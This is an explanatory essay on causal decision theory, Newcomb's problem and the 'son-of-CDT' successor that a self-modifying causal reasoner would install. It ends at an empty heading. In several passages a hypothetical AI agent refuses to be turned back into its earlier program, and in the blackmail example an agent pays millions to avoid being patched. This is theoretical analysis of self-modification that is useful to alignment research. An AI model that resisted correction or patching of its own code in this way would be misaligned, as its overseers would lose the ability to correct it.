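# What a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself into

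## What is causal decision theory, and when does it do badly?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start from the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. People disagree about which probabilities to use.

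Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the rule that you should choose the act you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen. Robert Stalnaker sketched the causal approach in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) calls CDT "the modern academic standard" but argues against it.

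The two rules usually agree. Studying for an exam, for example, is a good sign that you will pass because it helps you pass. The rules disagree when an act is a sign of something it does nothing to bring about, and in some of those cases people who follow CDT predictably end up poorer than people who don't. A CDT agent that foresaw such a case and could rewrite its own decision procedure would choose to replace CDT with a different one, nicknamed son-of-CDT.

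### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. You stand before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied you and guessed which you would do, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would one-box. The contents of the boxes will not change now. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which 99% of her past predictions were correct.

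| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) compares how much money you would expect on learning that you had done each act. If you learn that you one-boxed, it is 99% likely that the million was there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you learn that you two-boxed, it is 1% likely, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that if the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

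A causal reasoner assigns a probability p to the million already being in the box, and uses the same p for both acts because neither can change what is there. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whether the box is full or empty, so CDT favours it whatever p is. A CDT agent with some self-knowledge will guess that p is about 0.01, because it expects to two-box and expects the predictor to have foreseen this. It then compares $10,000 with $11,000. The two reasoners disagree only about whether p may depend on the act. The evidential reasoner used 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, and so compared $990,000 with $11,000.

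### How a causal reasoner imagines an act

To apply CDT, you need a way to work out what an act would change. The usual tool is a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Following a procedure from the work of Judea Pearl, you find the node for your act, cut the arrows leading into it, set it to the act you are considering, and recompute only what lies downstream. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes this with equations. Each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes, and to intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and replace the variable with a constant in the other equations. A CDT agent does this once for each available act and picks the act with the best result.

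*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an essay on the blog Minding Our Way, gives a small worked example. A palm reader's readings match people's destinies, and for $10 a surgeon will recarve your palm so that it reads well. A good destiny pays $100, a bad one pays $10, and you think them equally likely. The graph has arrows from destiny and from surgery to the reading, but none from surgery to destiny, so surgery changes only the reading. If you set surgery to "yes", destiny stays at even odds and you get $90 or $0, which averages $45. If you set it to "no", you get $100 or $10, which averages $55.

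Newcomb's problem has a similar graph. Your predisposition when the predictor examined you has one arrow to her prediction and another to your act. The prediction determines whether the box is full, and the box and the act together determine your payoff. Cutting the act off from its causes removes its only connection with the prediction, so p doesn't change.

Causal reasoning is plainly what you want in some cases, even if it looks like a blunder in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes a love of smoking and also, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A causal reasoner smokes. An evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, although abstaining protects nobody. Ellery Eells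 and others have tried to defend evidential decision theory here by arguing that an agent who knows its own desires already has whatever evidence the act would supply. But the same reasoning leads the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback if you favor one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper held that you can't consistently smoke and one-box, because in both cases something beyond your influence settles whether you get the million, and you decide only whether to get a further thousand. Much of two-boxers' confidence rests on this parallel.

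### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The same failure can arise without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein imagine two deterministic agents who play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating, each knowing that the other is an exact copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

In the causal graph, no arrow joins the two agents' acts, so a CDT agent assigns its copy the same probability p of cooperating whichever act it considers. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of p, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. The calculation gave weight to the payoffs of 3 and 0, which two identical deterministic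 agents can never receive. Soares and Fallenstein trace the error to cutting the graph at the agent's own act, which discards the logical connection between the two acts.

The argument still holds when the other player is not an exact copy of you. Suppose they do the same as you 90% of the time. Conditional on cooperating you expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and conditional on defecting you expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal decision theorist still calculates 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates, and so defects. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate in such a case. They add that an artificial agent could well face one when it deals with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to guess what it will do. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb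 problem, in which your twin's cooperation corresponds to the million and your own defection to taking the extra thousand.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Neal reckons that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on whether any of this counts against CDT. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) replies that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, so leaving the thousand behind would have left them with nothing. The predictor had set the million aside for people it expected to take one box, so "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If a one-boxer and a two-boxer face boxes with the same contents, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more.

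One-boxers object that everyone, including two-boxers, can see beforehand that people who take one box will mostly leave with a million and people who take two will mostly leave with a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. A game that paid only agents who pick the alphabetically first option would not show that picking alphabetically is rational. But Newcomb's predictor considers only what she expects you to take, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons.

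Lewis thought the exchange ended in a standoff. Causal decision theorists can't construct a reverse case in which a predictor announces that she will enrich people for making the choice that EDT condemns. Her announcement would make that choice good news, so EDT would favour it, which contradicts the setup. An evidential reasoner therefore can't foresee losing money by being rational, as evidential reasoners understand the word, while a causal reasoner can foresee losing money by being rational in the causal sense, and does in Newcomb's problem. This is uncomfortable for causal decision theorists but not contradictory, and Lewis was prepared to accept it.

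Neal, who also defends two-boxing, makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. On his account, she could be that accurate only by simulating your thoughts in detail, in which case you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you may be the simulation, your choice may well determine what is in the box, so taking only one box is rational even under CDT.

### Logical decision theory

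Logical decision theory (LDT), a more recent family of theories, gives up the assumption shared by the two sides that you must either one-box and abstain from smoking or two-box and smoke. In LDT, you choose as if setting the output of your decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Its best-known member is the functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Soares. Both CDT and FDT perform surgery on a graph, but CDT cuts at the agent's physical act, while FDT cuts at a node that stands for the output of the agent's decision function. Arrows run from that node to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast or the copy's act. So in the copy Prisoner's Dilemma an FDT agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates, and in Newcomb's problem it compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. It also smokes, since a lesion does not run or model anyone's decision function. The surgery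 is FDT's weak spot, because a function's output is a mathematical fact, and asking what would follow if it were different is a little like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which is friendly to LDT, concedes that the existing formal versions are incomplete.

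### Changing one's code is an act

A causal decision theorist can see that it pays to be a one-boxer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to two-box and also rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, because having the disposition leads the predictor to fill the box. Sjölander's diagram of Newcomb's problem shows how both can hold. It has no arrow from the act to the prediction, but it has one from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, since a predictor who studies you may pick up traces of how you decide. Suppose a policy-maker could set everybody's decision theory before the predictor got to work. By Sjölander's calculation, two-boxing CDT agents would out-earn one-boxing EDT agents only if giving people CDT instead of EDT raised the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than $1,000/$1,000,000, or one in a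 thousand. With a predictor who is 99% accurate about both groups, it raises that chance by 98 percentage points. The calculation is still causal, but the policy-maker intervenes on people's decision theories rather than on their acts.

People acquire new dispositions slowly, and sometimes fail to. A software agent might do it in one step, by editing its own code or writing a successor's, which is the case Arbital's *Son of CDT* considers. A CDT agent can treat the edit like any other act. It can add the edit to its causal graph as a node, set that node to each program it might install, and recompute the effects, including its own later choices and what other people predict after reading the new code. It can therefore decide which decision theory to follow, a question philosophers argue over, by the same causal reasoning it uses to choose boxes, and the program it is already running may not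 come out best.

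## What would a causal reasoner rewrite itself into?

Soares and Fallenstein work out the answer by extending the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy back in time. The payoffs are the same as before, but at the start there is only one agent, which follows CDT. At t=1 the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure. At t=2 somebody copies it. At t=3 each of the two agents can rewrite itself, and at t=4 they play each other without having communicated.

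### Before and after the copying

At t=1 the agent compares programs. If it keeps CDT, the copying will produce two CDT agents, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it installs a program that cooperates against a copy, the copying will produce two cooperators and it will get 2. The copy doesn't exist yet, so the agent's choice of program causally affects the copy's move, through the copying. Causal reasoning is therefore enough to lead the agent to replace CDT, without any notion of a logical connection between its move and the copy's.

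Now suppose the agent first considers rewriting itself at t=3. The copy is already at another machine, and neither agent's rewrite has a causal effect on the other's. By the same calculation that favoured defection, staying a CDT agent looks better by 1, whatever the probability that the copy will cooperate. So the agent rejects the program it would have accepted at t=1. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

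The calculation at t=3 would be correct for an outside programmer. As Soares and Fallenstein grant, if she could alter one of the two machines after the copying and leave the other alone, she would do best for her machine by setting it to defect. The agent makes the same calculation about itself, although its copy is making it too and can't reach a different answer.

The agent has the same preferences at t=3 as at t=1, but it holds different facts fixed when it imagines its options. The copy's program is still open at t=1 and counts as settled by t=3. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals its "optimization target", and they say that CDT's target drifts over time. At t=1 the agent can foresee this drift and judges it a loss, so it will pay to prevent it. Here it would pay up to 1 for the rewrite at t=1, but at t=3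 it would want more than 1 to accept the same program.

In a version on Arbital, Omega, the predictor in many tellings of Newcomb's problem, is due at 7:30am. At 7am a CDT agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it takes only the opaque box. At 8am, with Omega gone, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that Omega had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If that belief is right, the agent gets $1,000 from the transparent box and has $800 left after the two payments.

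The cooperating program is the best choice at t=1 only because the two agents will be in indistinguishable positions at t=4. If each could instead read a label marked "original" or "copy", and the agent at t=1 cared only about the original's payoff, it would do better to install a program that defects on reading "original" and cooperates on reading "copy", so that the original earns 3. The agent rewrites itself only to raise its own payoff, while it can still affect how the copy will behave.

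### The general rule

Soares and Fallenstein conclude from the timeline that, at any time t, CDT recommends that the agent modify itself to act from then on in whatever way was best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. The agent draws its causal graph at the rewrite and never redraws it with a later starting point.

This can go into a formula. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Let o range over possible outcomes, let U(o) be the value of an outcome, and let P_t be the agent's probabilities at time t. Write do(code_t = π) for the surgery on the causal graph that the previous section described, performed on the node for the code that the agent runs from t onwards. The successor's policy is then

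π* = argmax_π Σ_o U(o) × P_t(o | do(code_t = π))

where "argmax" means the policy that makes the sum as large as possible. When the successor later observes s, it does π*(s).

An agent that went on following CDT would instead choose, at each later time t′, the act a that maximises Σ_o U(o) × P_t′(o | do(act = a)), intervening on its present act and using probabilities updated on everything it has learned since. If nobody reads, copies or predicts its code, the code affects the world only through the agent's acts, and the two calculations agree. The successor studies for exams and looks both ways before crossing the road for the same reasons as its parent. The calculations differ when the code affects the world in some other way, such as through a predictor's scanner.

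The formula also has nearly the same form as the one Arbital gives for functional decision theory (FDT), which likewise chooses among whole policies. But FDT sets the algorithm's output everywhere at once, while the successor's formula models a physical event at a particular time and holds fixed everything that event cannot affect.

Choosing a policy instead of a single act makes a difference when the agent learns something before it acts. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts in the million only if she predicts that you would take one box on seeing it there. Say she is 99% accurate and reads the successor's new code. The policy "if the million is there, take only that box; if not, take the thousand" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy of always taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So a successor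 that sees both the million and the thousand leaves the thousand. Even evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking both at that point, because an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that many of his students defended one-boxing in the ordinary problem on the grounds that committing to it would make the million likely, and that they came to agree that the same reasoning applies to the transparent boxes.

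Parfit's Hitchhiker, a less contrived case that Arbital treats as equivalent, replaces Omega with a selfish driver. An agent is dying in the desert, and the driver will take it to town only if he can tell from its face that it will pay him $1,000 on arrival. A CDT agent would see no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves it in the desert. If the agent rewrote itself before the driver looked, its successor would pay, so the driver would take it to town and it would survive.

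The formula assumes that two programs with the same policy are interchangeable, which is reasonable as long as other people care only about what the agent would do. A causal reasoner who expected to meet the game that pays only for choosing alphabetically would have a causal reason to install alphabetical choice. The rule therefore describes the successor for a world in which other people respond only to the agent's behaviour, actual or predicted.

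### A rewrite at seven in the morning

Arbital applies the idea to Newcomb's problem with an agent that gains the power to edit its source code at 7am. Suppose Omega scans the agent at 8am and makes her prediction at 9am. If the agent installs one-boxing code at 7am, the scan will show one-boxing code, so with a 99% accurate Omega one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. An evidential reasoner or an FDT agent would use the same figures, but here they come from ordinary cause and effect. Now suppose Omega scanned the agent at 6am and still predicts at 9am. Nothing the agent does at 7am can change that scan, so two-boxing code is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore programs its successor to one-box if the scan came after 7am and two-box if it came before.

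The successor need not have a list of the Newcomb problems it will meet. The formula settles each case by one test, whether the other party's information descends causally from the new code:

| What the other party goes by | Does the rewrite affect it? | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| A scan made at 8am, used to predict at 9am | Yes | Takes one box |
| A scan made at 6am, used to predict at 9am | No | Takes both boxes |
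| A backup of the old code, read the following week | No | Takes both boxes |
| A clone made at 8am, in a Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Cooperates |
| A clone made at 6am, in a Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Defects |

The successor one-boxes only if the prediction is an effect of the rewrite, so a prediction made after 7am doesn't always qualify. In the third row, a predictor finds an old backup next Tuesday, reads it on Wednesday and fills the boxes on Thursday. The successor still two-boxes, because the predictor would have read the same backup whatever the agent had done at 7am. The hour matters only because nothing before it can be an effect of the rewrite. This leaves the successor exposed to anyone who kept a copy of the old code, including blackmailers.

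The difference doesn't come from how well the predictor knows the agent, either. Arbital stresses that an Omega who scanned at 6am foresees the rewrite, the resulting program, and what that program will do with the boxes. She may be just as accurate as an Omega who scanned at 8am. In the last row, both clones gain the power to rewrite themselves at 7am and both install the same successor, yet the two identical programs defect against each other and get 1 each. If the cloning had happened an hour or two later, the same two programs would have cooperated and got 2 each.

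The successor also keeps smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. One would make it take one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The other would stop it smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first and refuses the second, because committing not to smoke has no effect on the lesion. The formula gives the same answers, because code_t has a causal path to a later prediction but none to the lesion. So the successor can't be an evidential reasoner, even though it takes one box whenever Omega has scanned the new code.

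The edit can't affect scans, leaks or copies of the agent made before it, and more of these accumulate the longer the agent stays with CDT. If the edit takes little effort and the agent sees any real chance of facing Newcomb-like problems, it should make the edit immediately. The estimate on Arbital is that a sufficiently advanced AI would stick with CDT for 500 milliseconds.

### When the successor can't tell how old the scan is

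The cases so far specify when the predictor studied the agent. A real agent would often not know whether a predictor had studied its new code, its old code, or a second-hand report of either, and the formula has to give one answer for all of these possibilities.

Let p now stand for the predictor's accuracy, and let q be the probability that the prediction is a later one, resting on information about the new code. With probability 1 − q it is an earlier one, and the opaque box is then full with some fixed probability f, which the rewrite doesn't touch. A policy of one-boxing in this situation is worth

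q × p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × f × $1,000,000.

A policy of two-boxing is worth

q × (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × f × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The terms containing f are the same in both lines and cancel. One-boxing is better when

q × (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

that is, when q(2p − 1) is more than one in a thousand. The left-hand side is the amount by which one-boxing code raises the chance of a full box, so this is the threshold that Sjölander found for a policy-maker choosing other people's decision theories.

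With p = 0.99, a q of about 0.1% is enough, so the successor takes one box even if it is 99.8% sure that the predictor used the old code. At 60% accuracy q has to be above 0.5%, and at 51% it has to be above 5%. At 50.05% no q is large enough, and below that accuracy an evidential reasoner would also give up one-boxing.

These thresholds are low because the prize is large. The threshold is higher in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the successor faces a clone and doesn't know whether the cloning happened before or after the 7am rewrite. If it happened after, which has probability q, a cooperating policy earns 2 and a defecting policy earns 1. If it happened before, defecting is better by 1. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff only when q is above one half.

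The successor's parent ignores one consequence of this uncertainty when it writes the code. If q = 1% and p = 0.99, one-boxing has an expected advantage of $9,800 − $1,000 = $8,800, so the successor one-boxes. A predictor who has only the old code can work this out too, and if she is accurate she fills the box. The successor then gets the million from her as well, although its calculation didn't count that gain. Now suppose somebody offers to sell the successor information about how old the scan is. By the formula, the information is worth up to $990, because the successor could take the extra $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the scan is old. But a predictor working from the old code would foresee this too and leave the box empty. Buying the information therefore looks worthwhile by the successor's own calculation, but in nearly every case it loses the successor a million dollars.

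### Why the successor stays as it is

CDT fails to keep itself in place because it always judges its options from the present moment, whereas its successor keeps judging them as of 7am. Suppose that Omega scanned the successor at 8am, filled the boxes at 9am and went away, and that at 10am, before the successor has chosen, somebody offers to turn it back into a plain CDT agent. A plain CDT agent at 10am would see a $1,000 gain from two-boxing and no downside. The successor declines the offer because it asks which response to such offers was best as of 7am. If its code had disposed it to accept, Omega would have seen from the 8am scan that it would end up two-boxing, and would have left the opaque box empty.

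The same argument covers any later rewrite, because accepting or refusing a new program is an act and a policy covers every act. The 7am comparison therefore already included every policy on which the agent replaces itself later, and the agent would have installed one of those if it had been better. The successor may still accept a faster program, or one with a better memory, provided it serves the same 7am evaluation. It will not adopt a program that judges by a different starting point unless someone pays it enough to make that worthwhile by the 7am standard. In this sense the successor is reflectively stable by its own standard, though an agent that reasoned by logical decision theory (LDT) from the start would think the successor had made a mistake permanent.

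In a comment on *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay against CDT by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Vladimir Nesov suggested thinking of a CDT agent as not caring about anything outside its causal future. As time passes, more events drop out of that future, so the agent in effect keeps losing parts of its values. The rewrite stops the loss but doesn't restore what was already gone. At 10am, the successor still treats its policy as bearing on a box filled according to an 8am scan, though its parent would not have. It doesn't treat a box filled according to a 6am scan this way, because that scan came before the rewrite.

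The same reasoning governs any agents that the successor builds. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, they all inherit one "magic moment", when the original CDT agent first wrote code. Suppose that moment was 7am, and at noon the successor writes a program that will face an Omega who scanned the successor at 8am and predicted what it would build. If the new program used noon as its dividing moment, it would treat the 8am scan as beyond its influence and take both boxes. Omega would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The successor can avoid this by passing on 7am as the dividing moment, and by the 7am standard it should. The same applies to all later descendants. If two CDT agents differ only in that one rewrote itself at 7am and the other at noon, their descendants will always disagree about how to respond to an 8am scan, which is one reason critics call the dividing moment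 arbitrary.

*Son of CDT* places the successor between its parent and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), a member of the LDT family. A UDT agent acts as if it controls everything logically correlated with its decisions, while the successor acts as if it controls only the correlated things downstream of its own creation.

### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas here existed long before anyone combined them. In 1982, Brian Skyrms treated the choice of a decision procedure as a decision problem. Soares and Fallenstein cite him for this, and they take the term "self-recommending" from him and Christopher Meacham. A self-recommending theory would choose itself if given the choice. CDT is not self-recommending in any world where the agent expects predictors.

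The split in the successor's behaviour already appears in *The Newcomb Problem* (Burgess 2004). Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gets the information on which he will base his prediction. In the first stage you can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so you should commit yourself to one-boxing. In the second stage you can't, so you should take both boxes. Burgess was writing about a person facing one problem, not about source code, but correctly puts the boundary at the point when the predictor gets his information rather than when he makes the prediction. Schwarz calls the first half of this advice uncontroversial, saying that you should commit to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. By committing, Schwarz means turning your future self into an automaton that is sure to one-box.

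He takes that strong sense of commitment from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who called it "binding" in a 2004 paper on infinite decision problems. In some of those problems, an agent that makes each choice sensibly ends up with a disastrous series of choices unless it can bind itself to a whole plan. The three concluded that such disasters don't count against a decision theory if they befall only agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argued in 2010 that this excuse should be rejected, and that accepting it would also affect whether a decision theory ought to recommend itself. He proposed a procedure under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act, and so needs no rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein class this procedure with Dai's.

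Soares and Fallenstein list Arntzenius's 2008 paper among the attempts to patch CDT by letting the agent reconsider during deliberation, once it has seen which way it is leaning. Such a patch changes how the agent chooses an act, but not the agent's future code. It doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing looks $1,000 better however often the agent reconsiders.

Yudkowsky explicitly introduced self-modification in a 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, an early member of the LDT family. He argued that a causal or evidential reasoner able to modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless reasoner over a large class of problems. The pair of binding commitments about boxes and smoking also comes from that paper. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein added the timeline and the general rule, which specify exactly where the imitation ends.

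Arbital's introduction to logical decision theory (LDT) for philosophers, which Yudkowsky edited with others, defines "Son-of-CDT" as the algorithm that CDT self-modifies to. It attributes the term to logical decision theorists in general, without saying who coined it. By 2021 the term was common enough for a commenter called dxu, writing under Carlsmith's essay, to describe it as something people "have taken to calling" the result. Another commenter had imagined Alice and Bob, two convinced causal decision theorists who realise they can commit immediately to a sensible policy for all Newcomb-like problems. They work out the mathematics and end up with something close to LDT without ever doubting CDT. dxu replied that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes whenever Omega had made her prediction before their conversation, even if she had foreseen how it would end. Some people doubt that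 a causal reasoner would bother to write that exception for earlier predictions into its code.

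## Would it really keep two-boxing on earlier predictions?

The successor two-boxes on earlier predictions because its code contains an exception clause for them, and some readers doubt that a causal reasoner would write that clause. The agent has just worked out that it does better as a one-boxer, and an Omega who scanned it at 6am could have predicted the rewrite. Installing logical decision theory (LDT) without the exception seems simpler.

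### The quarrel of 2009

Yudkowsky argued about this in 2009 with a commenter on the forum LessWrong. The commenter imagined Omega examining the agent's code at 6:59, a minute before the rewrite. Omega can work out what the agent is about to become, and she fills the box if it will be a one-boxer. At seven o'clock, the commenter said, the agent is choosing between two programs, not between one box and two. One program is timeless decision theory, and the other is the same theory plus an instruction to use the old algorithm if Omega turns out to have made her prediction before seven. Even by CDT's own standard, the commenter saw "no motive for writing that exception".

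Yudkowsky replied that the motive is the thousand dollars in the transparent box, which the successor collects only if it has the clause. The agent doesn't reason that Omega knows it will change its code. If it gave that any weight, Yudkowsky said, it would already be a timeless reasoner and would one-box.

He is right about what CDT implies. For an agent comparing programs at 7am, choosing how to handle the earlier scan is itself a Newcomb problem, because Omega has already predicted which program the agent will write. Installing plain LDT corresponds to taking one box, and adding the clause corresponds to taking both. Anyone who accepts that CDT two-boxes in the original problem should expect it to add the clause for the same reason, which is to gain an extra $1,000.

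The commenter also pointed out that every timeless reasoner started out as something else, and saw no difference in principle between an agent that rewrote itself and an adult who hadn't understood the theory as a child. But the adult came to think that timeless decision theory was correct, while the self-modifying agent never changes its mind about how to evaluate an act. It installs the program CDT ranks first, which is the one with the clause. Somebody might persuade a CDT agent that LDT is correct, and it would then one-box on the 6:59 scan too, but because it had been persuaded, not because CDT had recommended the change.

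Towards the end, the commenter suggested that he and Yudkowsky disagreed because CDT in its usual form doesn't cover self-modification, and each had added it in his own way. The commenter had assumed that the old algorithm chooses a new one but doesn't "micromanage" its decisions, while Yudkowsky had assumed that the old algorithm may dictate what the new one does, case by case. The commenter thought his own way more sensible, partly because it gave better results, but allowed that Yudkowsky's was arguably closer to the spirit of CDT. He thought they would need a more precise language than English to settle the matter.

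The diagnosis correctly identifies the point of disagreement, but CDT has no rule against micromanaging. It ranks whatever acts are open to the agent, and whether the agent can write the clause depends on its tools. With the strongest tools, it could bind its future self completely, which is what Schwarz means by committing. With the weakest, it might have to choose a ready-made decision theory.

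Even if the parent could choose only among whole theories, the successor might be one of them. The general rule that Soares and Fallenstein give is a whole theory and needs no list of cases. The clause about earlier predictions looks like micromanagement because people describe the successor as LDT with an exception added. A parent that refused on principle to dictate individual decisions could hand over the general rule unchanged, and by CDT's standards it would still be the best theory available.

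### Three successors for a paperclip maximiser

The same doubt came up in a later LessWrong thread about what decision algorithm a CDT agent would give to a successor AI. One participant imagined a CDT agent that wants only to make paperclips and expects to meet Newcomb-like problems. It can keep control, or hand it to either an LDT successor with the clause or a plain LDT successor. The participant argued that it would choose plain LDT, because that successor would win more resources in problems whose predictions came before the handover, and so make more paperclips, and the agent could bring this about only by creating it. He agreed that a CDT agent would never precommit to acting like an LDT agent about correlations that already exist, but he thought that creating a successor was different.

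Another participant answered that it isn't. An agent that can rewrite its own code amounts to a series of agents, each choosing the next, and neither CDT nor LDT gives special weight to acts that happen inside the agent's head. The first participant then admitted assuming that starting a successor would force Omega to revise her prediction and put the million in the box. He accepted that this was a feature of one problem and had little to do with CDT. If Omega does revise her prediction after seeing the new program, the revised prediction is a later one, and nobody disputes that the successor should one-box on it.

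Suppose the agent expects two Newcomb problems. In the first, Omega made her prediction before the rewrite, and the opaque box is full with some fixed probability f. In the second, she will scan the new code and predict with 99% accuracy. The agent expects f × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from the first problem if it two-boxes and f × $1,000,000 if it one-boxes. From the second, it expects $11,000 if it two-boxes and $990,000 if it one-boxes, as before.

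| What the agent installs | Earlier prediction | Later prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it stays with CDT) | f × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 | f × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |
| LDT with the clause | f × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 | f × $1,000,000 + $991,000 |
| Plain LDT | f × $1,000,000 | $990,000 | f × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |

The program with the clause beats plain LDT by $1,000 whatever f is, as long as f is the same for both. Plain LDT comes out ahead only if f differs between the rows. An evidential reasoner would let it differ, because the agent's choice of program is evidence about what Omega foresaw. If f is 0.01 for the two programs that two-box on the earlier prediction and 0.99 for plain LDT, the totals become $22,000, $1,001,000 and $1,980,000. These are presumably the "better results" the 2009 commenter had in mind, and they are a fair forecast of how such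 agents would do. A CDT agent can make the same forecast but doesn't choose by it.

### When the clause isn't worth writing

The table also shows that the clause matters little to the agent. Moving from CDT to plain LDT gains the agent $978,000, and adding the clause gains another $1,000. If the agent can't write the clause, or if the clause would cost more than $1,000, it installs plain LDT.

It could cost that much in at least two ways. The successor would need to find out where each predictor's information came from, which may be slow or expensive. The clause could also contain a mistake. Suppose b is the probability that a mistake makes the successor two-box on the later prediction as well. Omega would read the faulty code and leave the box empty, so the mistake would cost $979,000. The expected loss, b × $979,000, exceeds the $1,000 gain once b is above about one in a thousand. An agent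 that thinks its chance of making such a mistake is higher than that should leave the clause out.

The gain also shrinks if earlier predictions are rare. If the agent sees only a 1% chance of ever meeting one, the clause is worth $10. If it sees no chance, it is indifferent between the two programs, and any saving in memory or running time would lead it to choose plain LDT.

An agent that can't write the clause is likely to end up richer than one that can. At 6am Omega would know that plain LDT was the best program the agent could write, so it would predict one-boxing and probably fill the box. Yet at 7am the same agent would pay up to $1,000 for a better code editor that let it write the clause.

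The stakes can be much higher than in Newcomb's problem, though. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original code and may release a computer virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. Once the virus is out, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. The patch can't causally affect a decision based on the old code, so a CDT agent that expects to be blackmailed anyway sees the patch as a loss of $50 million.

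In a footnote, they calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid being patched. The most it will pay depends on how likely it thinks it is that the simulated version of itself that the researcher consults also avoids the patch. It will pay up to $50 million if that probability is 1, and up to $25 million if it is one half. A plain LDT successor would refuse the researcher, so a CDT agent that foresaw this situation would have a very strong motive to write the exception.

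So whether a real causal reasoner would write the clause depends on how much is at stake in predictions based on information that other people collected before the rewrite, and on how easily it can tell old information from new. Under CDT, it always has some reason to prefer the clause when it expects to face such predictions, but the gain may be $10 or tens of millions.

### One algorithm or many?

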